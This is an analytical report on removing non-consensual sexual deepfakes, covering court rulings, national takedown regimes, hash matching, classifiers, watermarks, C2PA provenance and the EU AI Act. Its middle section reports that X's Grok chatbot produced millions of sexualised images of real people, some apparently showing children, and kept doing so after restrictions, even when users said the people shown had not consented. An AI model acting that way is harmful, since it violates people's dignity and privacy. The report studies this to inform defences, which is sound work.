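A German court had ordered something similar before the Russmedia ruling. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and science journalist, appeared in a deepfake video that advertised a weight-loss product. Meta removed the video when he reported it, but took down an almost identical one only after he contacted it again. He asked a court in Frankfurt to stop Meta from distributing any video with the same content, but the lower court refused.

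On 4 March 2025 the appeal court ruled for him in urgent proceedings. Once a host has received notice of an unlawful post, it must also block posts with equivalent content without waiting for another notice, MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* reports. The court treated posts with the same text and image as equivalent even if someone has changed the resolution, size or cropping, applied a colour filter, or added a caption that doesn't alter the message, according to Heise's *Doctor wins in court*.

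The Frankfurt test would probably cover all ten copies of Nora's picture in the earlier example, including the captioned ones that the US duty may miss. It covers whatever a person would recognise as the same picture, so a company would need a perceptual hash or something better to find the copies, and would still miss some. Like the US duty, the test probably wouldn't cover a second deepfake made from the same portrait.

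Trade mark and copyright owners won this kind of protection in Germany much earlier. Hamburg's authority cites decisions from 2004 onwards that required eBay to act against repeated trade mark violations after receiving a notice. Deepfake victims are asking for roughly the same protection that brand owners already have against sellers of counterfeit goods.

Hirschhausen's lawyers at SKW Schwarz call the decision a legal milestone, and Meta can't appeal it. But it came from urgent proceedings in one regional court, and courts elsewhere in Germany don't have to follow it. A case over a fake quotation has since brought the question back to the CJEU.

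The Green politician Renate Künast sued Meta in April 2021 over a quotation that misrepresents something she said on television in 2010 and had circulated on Facebook for at least six years. She wants damages, and she wants Meta to find and delete posts with the same meaning without waiting for her to report each one. She told the judges that a private person can't hire 30 people to search the world for such posts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suspended the case in February 2025 to wait for the Russmedia ruling (Etteldorf 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes*). On 27 October 2026 it referred several questions to the CJEU, and there is still no final judgment (Nicolaus 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*).

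Nora's case would be easier than Künast's in one respect, because software can recognise most copies of a picture, but people can reword a false quotation in many ways. If the CJEU requires companies to search for posts with the same meaning, it will probably have to say how much judgment they must use. The 2019 ruling allowed companies to use automated tools, and some German courts and lawyers also accept a final check by a person.

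| Legal route | What sets it off | Altered copies on the same service | Copies on other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 request | A request from the person shown | Unsettled | The controller must tell others it can reasonably reach |
| Order of the kind allowed in 2019 | A court order, after a finding that the post is illegal | Covered if the host needn't judge each one | Need separate orders |
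| Frankfurt decision | One notice to the host | Covered, including crops, filters and captions | Need separate notices |
| Russmedia ruling | The submission of an advert with sensitive data | Hamburg's authority thinks a notice triggers a search | The operator must try to prevent copying |

### Australia, India and South Korea

Outside the EU, some governments rely more on a regulator or public agency to get content removed. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order the person who posted an intimate image, or the service that hosts it, to remove it within 24 hours. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of Australian women on the website MrDeepFakes. He had refused to obey a removal notice, and a court had already fined him A$25,000 for contempt in 2023.

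The penalty may deter others, but it came nearly two years after the contempt fine and removed nothing from the internet. MrDeepFakes had closed in May 2025, four months before the penalty, after a company withdrew an essential service. The closure took down far more images than the case against one user could have, though it didn't remove copies that visitors had saved.

Since 20 February 2026, India has given platforms two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about an intimate image, including an artificially altered one. They have three hours, down from 36, to comply with a court or government order to remove unlawful content. If Nora reports her picture 48 hours after it goes up on a network where the rate of new views halves every 24 hours, removing it two hours later prevents about 24% of its lifetime views. Removing it 48 hours after her report, the limit under US and UK law,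 prevents about 6%.

India's two-hour limit leaves little time to check whether a complaint is genuine. A small service with no moderators on duty at night would have to remove the picture automatically or miss the deadline, so false reports probably pose a greater risk to adult performers than under the US law. It isn't clear how often platforms meet the limit.

South Korea's Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center, which the government set up in 2018, looks for copies of a victim's images and asks websites to delete them, at no charge to the victim. If Nora lived there, the centre's staff could do much of the searching and form-filling that she has to do herself.

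The centre helped 10,305 people in 2024, up from 8,983 in 2023. Cases involving fabricated or edited images rose from 423 to 1,384 over the same period. The centre handled about 300,000 instances of deletion support in 2024, or about 29 per person. That is nearly three times the average of 10.9 images that women brought to the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline. The two organisations count different things, but the Korean figure suggests how many copies trained staff can find by searching.

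The centre's total measures how much deletion work its staff did. It may include requests that websites ignored and repeated requests about the same reposted picture, so it can't show how many of the 10,305 people no longer have images online.

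## What can removal not reach?

Staff at the Korean centre can only search for copies of pictures that already exist. If the acquaintance runs Nora's portrait through the app again, the new fake won't be on any hash list.

Hash matching therefore loses value as the share of new pictures grows. If a share s of all harmful uploads is new and the software recognises a share b of the rest, the share it stops is

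b × (1 − s)

If hash-matching software recognises 80% of known pictures, it stops 72% of harmful uploads when one in ten is new, 40% when half are new, and 8% when nine in ten are new. Better hashes can raise the recognition rate, but even perfect matching can stop only uploads of known pictures. Google estimates that about 90% of the child abuse imagery it reports is already known, which would put the share of new pictures near 10%. The real share of new pictures is probably higher, because known pictures are the easiest to find. Nobody seems to have published a figure for sexual deepfakes of adults.

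### How fast the supply is growing

Official counts of new AI-made images exist mainly for child abuse material. In 2025 the IWF's assessors found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, so the number of still images seems to have fallen.

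The count rose again in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images between January and June, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. Analysts found and graded these images, so each count depends partly on where they looked. AI material is still a small part of their work, with the 8,029 items making up about 1.6% of all the images and videos they assessed in 2025.

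NCMEC's figures rise much more steeply, from 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to its page *Generative AI (GAI)*. An earlier version of the page gave 1.5 million for 2025, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that anyone could act on.

Even the smaller total is a poor measure of the number of new pictures. Only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Another 145,000 concerned people who had used an AI tool on an existing abuse file without a written prompt, and more than 200,000 contained no explanation of how AI was involved. Companies also seem to overlook much of this material. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000.

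Reports of computer-generated abuse material to the Irish Internet Hotline rose 325%, from 363 in 2024 to 1,544 in 2025. Most of these reports involved cartoons and drawings, according to the hotline's *Annual Report 2025*, so the rise isn't a measure of realistic deepfakes.

Children's own reports are closer to Nora's situation. Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the fakes may come from ordinary photo editing.

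### Three million pictures in 11 days

For adults, the best evidence on supply comes from Grok, X's built-in chatbot. A user can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the result appears in the same public thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that this makes creating and publishing a fake a single step.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, added image editing in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that monitors online abuse, then sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. AI-assisted analysis classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million such images in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times put the number showing women at 1.8 million or more over nine days.

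CCDH's broad definition of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains, and took no account of consent. So some of the 3 million were not intimate images in the legal sense, or showed people who had asked for them.

About 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. X was slow to remove them, and 29% of those in the sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That percentage is based on only about 100 pictures, because the sample included one in every 230 images. CCDH also found that images stayed available at their own web addresses after X removed the posts containing them. A victim who sees the post disappear could easily think the picture is gone too.

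No system of reports and hashes could have kept up with three million pictures. That is more than StopNCII's users had hashed in the scheme's first four years. Reviewing all three million at 30 seconds each would take 25,000 hours.

X could do more by changing Grok. By 15 January it had announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the changes reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the separate Grok assistant on X, and relied partly on blocking by country. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

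To measure what remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could check 50,041 in which it had generated an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had produced one. Leaving out the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, and the share passed 6% on one day.

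The restrictions probably explain part of the drop from 65% to 3%, but the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted one only if a user had explicitly requested it and the person in it looked real. The early craze may also have faded on its own.

Those 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of them. Suspending those nine accounts might have prevented as much abuse as removing hundreds of posts, at least until the users opened new accounts.

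Regulators acted quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to take measures against Grok. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. In February, Ofcom (2026) described limits in how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots, so it might find a similar tool outside a social network harder to control.

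X restricted Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but Ofcom's investigation is still open. It did not reach the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke its duties until October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised pictures after the restrictions, even when users said that the people shown hadn't consented.

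The episode is a strong argument for preventing harmful content from being generated. When a tool refuses a request, nobody has to find, report or hash the result, and in Grok's case the refusal also prevents the first publication. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for rules that make AI products safe by design and for a ban on nudification tools. The UK now has such a ban. In the US, the FTC's letters to "nudify" sites were about removal forms, which don't stop the sites from producing images.

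But this approach needs a company that controls the tool and must answer to others, as X must to its advertisers, staff and regulators. A person running a freely available model on a home computer has none of these, and later changes by the model's developer will not affect the copy already on that computer.

### Judging pictures nobody has seen

A service can try to catch new pictures with a classifier, which learns from labelled examples and scores each upload on how likely it is to show, say, nudity or child abuse. The service blocks or reviews anything that scores above a threshold. A classifier doesn't need a list of known images, but it makes more mistakes than hash matching.

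The Grok study gives an idea of how many false flags to expect. Fontana and colleagues had a general-purpose AI model screen all 50,041 conversations, and a person checked the 2,643 it flagged. The person confirmed 1,526 of them. The other 1,117 (42%) were false flags, which is 2.3% of the conversations that didn't contain such an image. At that rate, a network with 100 million uploads a day would have 2.3 million false flags daily, more than ten times as many as in the earlier hash-matching example. Checking them would take about 2,400 moderators. A classifier built for the task would probably do better.

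The model also missed cases, and it is hard to tell how many. Fontana and colleagues tested it on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. It caught more than 98% of the true cases, which means it wrongly cleared about one of the 100 it had not flagged. They conclude that it probably missed few cases overall. But it cleared 47,398 conversations in the full collection, and if one in 100 of those was a mistake, it missed about 470 cases, nearly a third as many as they confirmed. One error in the test is too few to estimate that rate reliably.

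People disagree about these pictures too. Three of the researchers labelled the 200 conversations independently, and they sometimes differed over whether the person was real or whether the picture counted as intimate.

Harmful pictures are also rare, which makes false flags a bigger problem. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) reports that its tools processed about 1.1 trillion files in six months and found 1.4 million suspected abuse files, or one in about 780,000. The count of suspected files doesn't separate hash matches from classifier results. A classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent file in 1,000 would have produced more than a billion false flags from the same files, about 780 for every suspected file.

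The main problem with pictures of adults is establishing consent, and better software won't solve it. A classifier can estimate whether a picture shows a nude woman, but it can't tell whether she agreed to its publication. On a network that bans nudity, detecting nudity is enough, and a classifier might have stopped Nora's picture before anyone saw it. A network that allows adult content needs other evidence. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*, Ofcom says platforms should combine hash matching with tools that look at keywords and behaviour. For example, a new account that posts a nude picture with an accountant's full name might deserve a moderator's attention even if the picture isn't on any hash list.

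### How 99.6% can come down while material disappears from view

Some pictures stay up even though everyone agrees they are illegal, because those who can remove them won't, or because nobody outside can open them. The Irish Internet Hotline's figures show that a removal rate can easily fail to reflect this.

The hotline reports that 99.6% of the child abuse material it assessed in 2025 was removed at its source. It also warns that a growing number of sites have moved behind paywalls, memberships or cryptocurrency payments. By law and policy, the hotline doesn't pay for access. Its analysts can still see preview images and forum titles that strongly suggest abuse, but they can't open the material to confirm it, so they can't act on it.

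Both statements can be true because the hotline calculates the rate only from material its analysts have assessed. Suppose 2,000 illegal items are online and half move behind a paywall.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Items online | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Items that analysts can assess | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Items removed | 1,992 | 996 |
| Removal rate for assessed items | 99.6% | 99.6% |
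| Share of all items removed | 99.6% | 49.8% |

The size of the hidden part is unknown, but other figures suggest a large shift. Reports that the hotline's analysts could confirm and send for removal fell by 53% in 2025, to 7,877, while the cases they followed through INHOPE's shared system rose by 49%, to 41,931. The hotline says the amount of illegal material now exceeds what "reactive removal alone can address".

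Its results for intimate images have the same limitation. It had 96% of publicly accessible pictures removed, and removal took between three minutes and 24 hours, according to the Irish Examiner's *Reports of computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose 325% last year* (2026). Of the 459 cases in which someone had already shared a picture, 456 involved public pages and only three involved private or encrypted messages. Private sharing is unlikely to be that rare, because a victim can find a public page by searching for her name but usually learns about a private chat only if someone in it tells her.

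If the acquaintance sends Nora's picture to an encrypted group chat, the service generally depends on a member to report it. Even if the service closes the whole group, members keep the files they have saved. The UK's planned deletion orders won't apply to a viewer who has committed no offence.

### Delisting, blocking and payments

When a site's owner ignores Nora, a search engine can still delist the site's pages, an internet provider can make it harder to reach by blocking its address, a payment company can stop processing its payments, and a hosting company can take it offline.

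Delisting suits an open forum like the one in Nora's case, but it does little against a closed forum, because search engines usually can't index its pages and its members already know the address.

Blocking by country protects people unevenly because it depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. X's restrictions on Grok relied partly on country blocks, and some services have blocked UK visitors to avoid Ofcom's rules. Someone abroad could still make a fake of a woman in Manchester, and her relatives overseas could still see it. No one seems to have measured how much exposure country blocks prevent.

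Paid sites are harder for hotlines to inspect, but they depend on companies that can cut off their income. Mick Moran, who runs the Irish hotline, has asked financial institutions to help stop people from selling abuse material through their services. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance joined the IWF to try to identify people who buy and sell this material on its platform, but it is too early for results.

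*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual deepfakes, also recommends stricter rules for payment processors, file-sharing services and sites that host AI models. Each of these companies serves many communities, so one decision can affect all of them. The paper warns that overly broad rules could cause harm. For example, a payment company that refused all sexual material would cut off adult performers who publish their own pictures.

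Evidence on whether enforcement reduces hosting is mixed. Abuse reports that the Irish hotline traced to the Netherlands fell from 11,779 in 2024 to 1,289 in 2025, and those traced to Germany fell from 4,582 to 13. The hotline credits enforcement in those countries. But its total number of reports rose by almost 11%, partly because it expanded its international monitoring, and 59% of the material it dealt with in 2025 was hosted in Vietnam. Some sites probably moved to new hosts, although the figures don't track individual sites between countries.

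### What followed when a deepfake site closed

MrDeepFakes, a large deepfake pornography site, closed in May 2025, about a week after the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on three other websites over a year and found no overall slowdown, as people mostly moved elsewhere. In that year, all three sites had more posting and more contributor activity than MrDeepFakes had in its seven years.

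The closure can't explain all of that growth. The paper found that people moved unevenly between sites and not only because of the shutdown, and better image generators may have attracted people who had never used MrDeepFakes. But the result makes it hard to hope that closing one site discourages its users. MrDeepFakes had opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018.

Counts of new posts don't measure what the closure did for people whose pictures were already there. Those pictures could reappear only if someone had saved them and posted them again. Fans may well have saved and reposted fakes of a famous singer, but far fewer people would have had a reason to save a fake of a private person like Nora. The closure may therefore have removed the last public copy of many such pictures.

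## Do watermarks and provenance records make removal easier?

Hash matching helps only after someone has judged a picture, and the acquaintance can always make another. A generator's mark is in the picture from the start, so a network could use it to find a fake that nobody has reported yet and trace it to the tool that made it. But the mark doesn't show whether Nora agreed to the picture, and her claim to have it removed depends on that.

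### What a provenance record contains and how it gets lost

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. C2PA calls its record a manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manifest contains signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that writes manifests. Adobe's Creative Cloud programs and some image generators also write them.

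The program that makes the file writes the statements, adds a cryptographic hash of the file and signs the result with a private key. A certificate shows whose key it is. Anyone can then check that nobody has changed the statements since signing and that they belong to this file. The check doesn't prove that the statements are true or complete. C2PA's designers didn't intend it to establish whether a picture is authentic, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that some of its advocates have overstated what it can do.

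The link between a provenance record and its file breaks easily because it depends on a cryptographic hash. When a network compresses or resizes an upload, it writes a new file with different bits. It may then drop the manifest or keep one that no longer matches the file. Networks have ordinary reasons to remove such data, since it takes up space and can reveal where someone took a photograph.

Papers differ on how often platforms remove provenance data on upload. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says "some" social media sites do, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says it happens on most upload paths, and *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) says platforms do it routinely. Even if the app that made Nora's picture had attached a manifest, the copies on the second and third networks could easily have lost it.

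### Two ways to find the record again

C2PA lets the signer store a copy of the manifest online and find it from the picture itself, using a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark is a faint, invisible pattern in the pixels that encodes a number, or key. Software reads the key from any copy that still carries the pattern and uses it to look up the manifest. The fingerprint is a perceptual hash or a learned descriptor that the signer computes when publishing the picture and puts in a registry. Software computes the same kind of code from a copy and searches the registry for the closest entry.

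A watermark has to be added to a picture before its release, while a fingerprint also works for pictures already in an archive. But any fingerprint lookup could return the wrong entry, and that risk grows as the registry gets larger, as it does with a hash list. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that C2PA's list of approved methods held 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints by September 2026.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a design in which the watermark carries a short key, a shared ledger gives the address of the manifest for that key, and the manifest contains a fingerprint of the original picture. The software compares this fingerprint with the copy. If they don't match, the watermark probably belongs to another picture, and the software shouldn't attach that picture's history to the copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that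 a mismatch gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

### How well watermarks survive

The October 2026 benchmark that compared perceptual hashes also tested watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran openly available watermarking programs at 25 settings in all and marked 85 photographs with each. They then compressed, resized and otherwise altered the marked photographs.

Eighteen of the 25 settings qualified. The software needed a licence that allows commercial use, and it had to read at least 95% of the watermark's bits correctly after ordinary JPEG compression, even on the hardest group of photographs. The researchers also required evidence that an unmarked picture would rarely match a given key. All 18 survived resizing as well.

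A watermark reader can get nearly every bit right and still not recover the whole key. The setting with the best overall score, from a program called PixelSeal, hides 256 bits in each picture. After compression it got 98.8% of them right, or about three errors per picture, and recovered a perfect key from only 32% of the pictures. A service that knows which key to expect can tolerate a few errors. An unmarked picture should match any given key on about 128 of the 256 bits by chance, and the researchers required 167 matches, which an unmarked picture would reach about once in 1.6 million comparisons. Every marked picture passed this test after compression.

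TrustMark, a family of watermarks, corrects errors automatically. At its default strength it recovered the exact key from every compressed picture, but the correction also produces false alarms. The software changes the bits it reads into the nearest valid key if one is close enough, and the random bits from an unmarked picture are sometimes that close. Depending on the version, TrustMark's own detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked photographs when it read each one in four forms. None of those readings matched the key the researchers expected.

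So a service should look up a key before it trusts a detection. In a larger test, TrustMark detected a mark in 2.7% of altered versions of unmarked pictures. At that rate, a network with 100 million unmarked uploads a day would get 2.7 million false alarms a day. But TrustMark's keys are 61 bits long, so there are about 2.3 billion billion possible keys. If a registry held a billion of them and the false readings were spread evenly over all possible keys, only about one false alarm every two years would match a registered picture.

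The researchers also marked the items in their fingerprint test and altered the marked copies in the same ways. The table shows the share of altered copies that each method recognised.

| Material and fingerprint | Watermark | Fingerprint | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Images, PDQ | 62% | 49% | 64% |
| Sound, Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video, vPDQ | 92% | 58% | 92% |

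As in the hash test, the figures for ordinary reposts are probably higher. The watermark and the DINOv2 fingerprint failed on partly different pictures, so their combined figure is seven points above the watermark's alone and eight above the fingerprint's. But the watermark recognised most of the pictures that PDQ, the hash StopNCII uses, recognised.

Video gained the most, but that result is for a service that knows which key to expect, unlike a network checking uploads against a list. If the network applied the same test to a list of 2 million keys, an unmarked video would match about 1.2 of them by chance on average, so the network would have to require closer agreement and would recognise fewer copies. Computers with different processors also read some bits of the same marked video differently because they convert colours differently.

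The sound watermark holds only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 keys. Two of the 200 marked recordings in the test received the same key. The watermark could help show that a cloned voice came from a model, but it couldn't identify each recording that a busy voice service makes.

People who try to remove or forge marks can sometimes succeed, so Kazempourradi and colleagues would treat a match as a pointer to a record, never as proof.

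### Adding a mark changes the fingerprint

A watermark alters an image slightly, and some fingerprints are sensitive to that change. The researchers compared each image's fingerprints from before and after watermarking. The two no longer matched for 62.0% of images with the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard for identifying files by their content, compared with 5.7% for DINOv2 and 0.3% for PDQ.

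This matters if a registry stores the unmarked picture's fingerprint. In the test, ISCC matched 47% of altered marked copies when the registry held fingerprints of the marked pictures, but only 19% when it held those of the unmarked originals. A company that marks its output should therefore fingerprint the version it releases.

Victims' hashes don't have this problem because victims like Nora hash copies saved from the network, which already contain any mark. The problem could arise in generators' own records if one part of a company's software logs a picture before another part marks it.

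### What a mark could add to a takedown

A moderator who reviews Nora's picture under the US or UK removal law doesn't need to know whether a model made it, because both laws cover real and fake images. A record from the generator may still help Nora if her employer sees the picture, because it would be better evidence than her word that the picture is fake.

Marks may be more useful for finding pictures that nobody has reported. Suppose a tenth of a network's 100 million daily uploads carry a readable AI mark. Most of those 10 million pictures will be harmless, so the mark alone does little to narrow the search. But if the network also runs a nudity detector, and one marked picture in 1,000 contains nudity, moderators would have 10,000 pictures a day to review. At 30 seconds each, that is a day's work for about ten people. Moderators would still have to decide whether each picture shows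 a real person and whether that person consented.

A mark could also lead back to the account that made the picture. The public record probably wouldn't name the acquaintance, and shouldn't, since anyone could read it. But the company could keep its own record of which account received which key. After a report from Nora, it could close the account and search for other fakes made from the same portrait. It could hash those too, so that networks could block pictures Nora has never seen. The drawback is that the company could trace every user's pictures, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

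Hash lists could also hold keys. If the first network's moderators confirmed that Nora's picture broke the rules, the network could share the picture's key and PDQ hash. Another network would then recognise a copy that matched either one. By the benchmark's figures, this would raise the proportion of altered copies found from 49% to 64%.

### A log of everything a generator makes

A generator can also help without marking its pictures, by keeping a log of their fingerprints. A network that receives a suspicious upload could check it against the log. This works even if the copy has lost its manifest, and it doesn't require changing how the picture looks.

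An ordinary log would create two privacy problems. Fingerprints can reveal something about the pictures, and perhaps about the prompts used to make them, so a leak would expose the generator's users. Anyone querying the log would also have to show the company the picture or its fingerprint, which someone in Nora's position may not want to do.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a log that keeps both sides private. Its method, DinoHash, takes the 768 numbers DINOv2 produces to describe a picture, reduces them to 96, and records the sign of each as 1 or 0 to make a 96-bit code. The researchers also trained the network to resist deliberate attempts to confuse it, and report that its codes kept 12% more of their bits after ordinary changes than the best earlier watermarks and hashes.

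The lookup works as follows:

1. Several organisations, such as the generator's owner and a regulator, jointly create one encryption key. Anyone can encrypt with it, but decrypting requires an agreed number of them to cooperate.
2. The generator hashes each picture it makes, encrypts the hash with the joint key, signs it and adds it to the log.
3. Someone with a suspicious picture hashes it and encrypts the hash with the same key.
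4. The servers compute the Hamming distance between the query and the entries without decrypting either, using a technique called homomorphic encryption.
5. The organisations together decrypt only the answer, which shows whether the log contains a close match and where it came from.

No single organisation can read the log or the query. If the log has no match, the system passes the picture to a program that estimates whether a model made it. Singhi and colleagues included this program because they don't expect every generator to keep a log.

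The design needs more evidence on false matches. Singhi and colleagues calculate the rate by treating each bit of an unrelated picture's hash as a coin toss. On that assumption, if a service accepts codes that differ in up to 13 of the 96 bits, a false match would occur about six times in 100 trillion comparisons. A service with a log of a billion pictures and 100 million queries a day would still get about 6,000 false matches a day. The true number is probably higher, since the same assumption made close matches between PDQ hashes look much rarer than they were.

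Comparing encrypted hashes also takes far more computing than comparing ordinary ones, so a network might look up only pictures that people have reported. That would suit Nora's case reasonably well, since a single query could identify the generator, but it wouldn't help if the app that made the fake keeps no log.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the images, video, sound and text these systems produce, in a form that software can read and that lets others detect that the content is artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

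The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. That exemption clearly doesn't cover turning a portrait into a nude. The duty also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. According to the law firm Cobalt (2026), content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark.

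The Act doesn't choose a technique, but a voluntary code of practice from June 2026 generally asks for images, video and sound to carry both an invisible watermark and signed data attached to the file. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the code's drafters asked for both because they thought no single technique meets all four requirements. The code doesn't mention C2PA by name, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that fits the description of the signed data. A log of outputs is optional, and according to another law firm, PLMJ, a log alone isn't enough to comply.

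Companies that sign the code also agree to keep any marks they recognise in images that users upload, and to forbid users from removing marks. Ninety-five organisations have signed the code's section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission (2026).

The code could also make checking easier. Google's SynthID watermark and other companies' marks can each be read only with the right detector. IPTC describes fact-checkers uploading a picture to each company's system in turn. For Nora, that would mean sending a fake nude of herself to one company after another. Signatories must offer a free detector and, by 2 February 2027, have a common way to direct a query to the right one. If the common system can read marks on the user's own device, victims and helplines could identify the generator without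 sending the picture to companies.

Uploading is the weak point because a network that only distributes other people's pictures has no duty under Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only "strongly encouraged" such services to preserve marks. Even if the generator complies fully, the first network can delete the signed record without breaking the Act. The watermark may survive, which is probably a large part of the reason for asking for both a watermark and a signed record.

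The acquaintance has no labelling duty either. The Act requires people and organisations that publish deepfakes to label them, but it exempts anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. He may still face punishment under other laws for publishing the picture.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which gave older systems their extra four months, also bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate material without the consent of the person shown. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and general systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because they lack adequate safeguards. A system meant to make intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

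For sexual deepfakes, the ban is a more direct rule than marking. A company that obeys it wouldn't have made Nora's picture, so there would be nothing to mark. Marks help mainly when a lawful generator's safeguards fail, as Grok's did.

### Origin is not consent

A network can't tell from an AI mark whether the person pictured agreed to publication, which is its main question. If an adult performer retouches her own pictures with AI and publishes them, they should stay up even though they carry a mark. A real photograph posted by a former partner without permission should come down, but it has no AI mark to flag it. Real photographs still make up most of the images that the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline reports. A signed provenance record from a camera could even hurt the people in those photographs by confirming to strangers that a leaked picture is genuine.

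A missing mark is weak evidence of whether a picture is AI-made or real. Suppose a tenth of the pictures on a network are AI-made and half of those have a readable mark. A picture without one still has a 5.3% chance of being AI-made. If 99% had readable marks, the chance would fall to 0.1%, and a moderator could reasonably treat an unmarked picture as a photograph. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a service could treat missing provenance data as suspicious only if ordinary photographs carried it too. Until then, the service would also be treating ordinary photographs from older phones as suspicious.

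Cost isn't much of an obstacle for companies willing to add marks. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that running PixelSeal costs about a quarter of a cent per 1,000 megapixels, so marking three million one-megapixel pictures would cost less than $8 in computing. But the maker of a nudify app gains nothing from helping others trace its pictures, and someone running a free model at home can leave out the marking step.

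Supporters present marks as a partial measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends C2PA records as one layer of defence alongside watermarks, logs and contracts. The case for partial coverage is that one company's decision can mark millions of pictures, including new ones that no hash list contains.

The earlier formula for hash matching, b × (1 − s), needs only one more term to show how much this might add. Let g be the share of new harmful pictures that come from generators that add marks, and r the share of those marks that stay readable. If s is again the share of harmful uploads that are new, hashes and marks together flag

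b × (1 − s) + g × r × s

The table keeps the earlier recognition rate for known pictures, b = 80%, and uses r = 62%, the benchmark's figure for altered images.

| Share of harmful uploads that are new | Hashes alone | With marks, if g = 10% | With marks, if g = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 43% | 56% |
| 90% | 8% | 14% | 36% |

Marks help most with new pictures, which hash matching is worst at catching. If half of all new fakes came from generators that mark their output, a service that receives mostly new pictures would flag more than four times as many as with hashes alone. A moderator would still need to judge consent for these extra pictures. An ordinary first upload may keep its mark more than 62% of the time.

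The result depends mostly on g, which can't be estimated from a company's count of marked images. Google could mark every picture its generators make without changing g much if people who make sexual deepfakes mostly use other tools. Outsiders could better estimate how much marking helps victims if networks looked for a mark in each picture they removed as non-consensual and published the share that had one.
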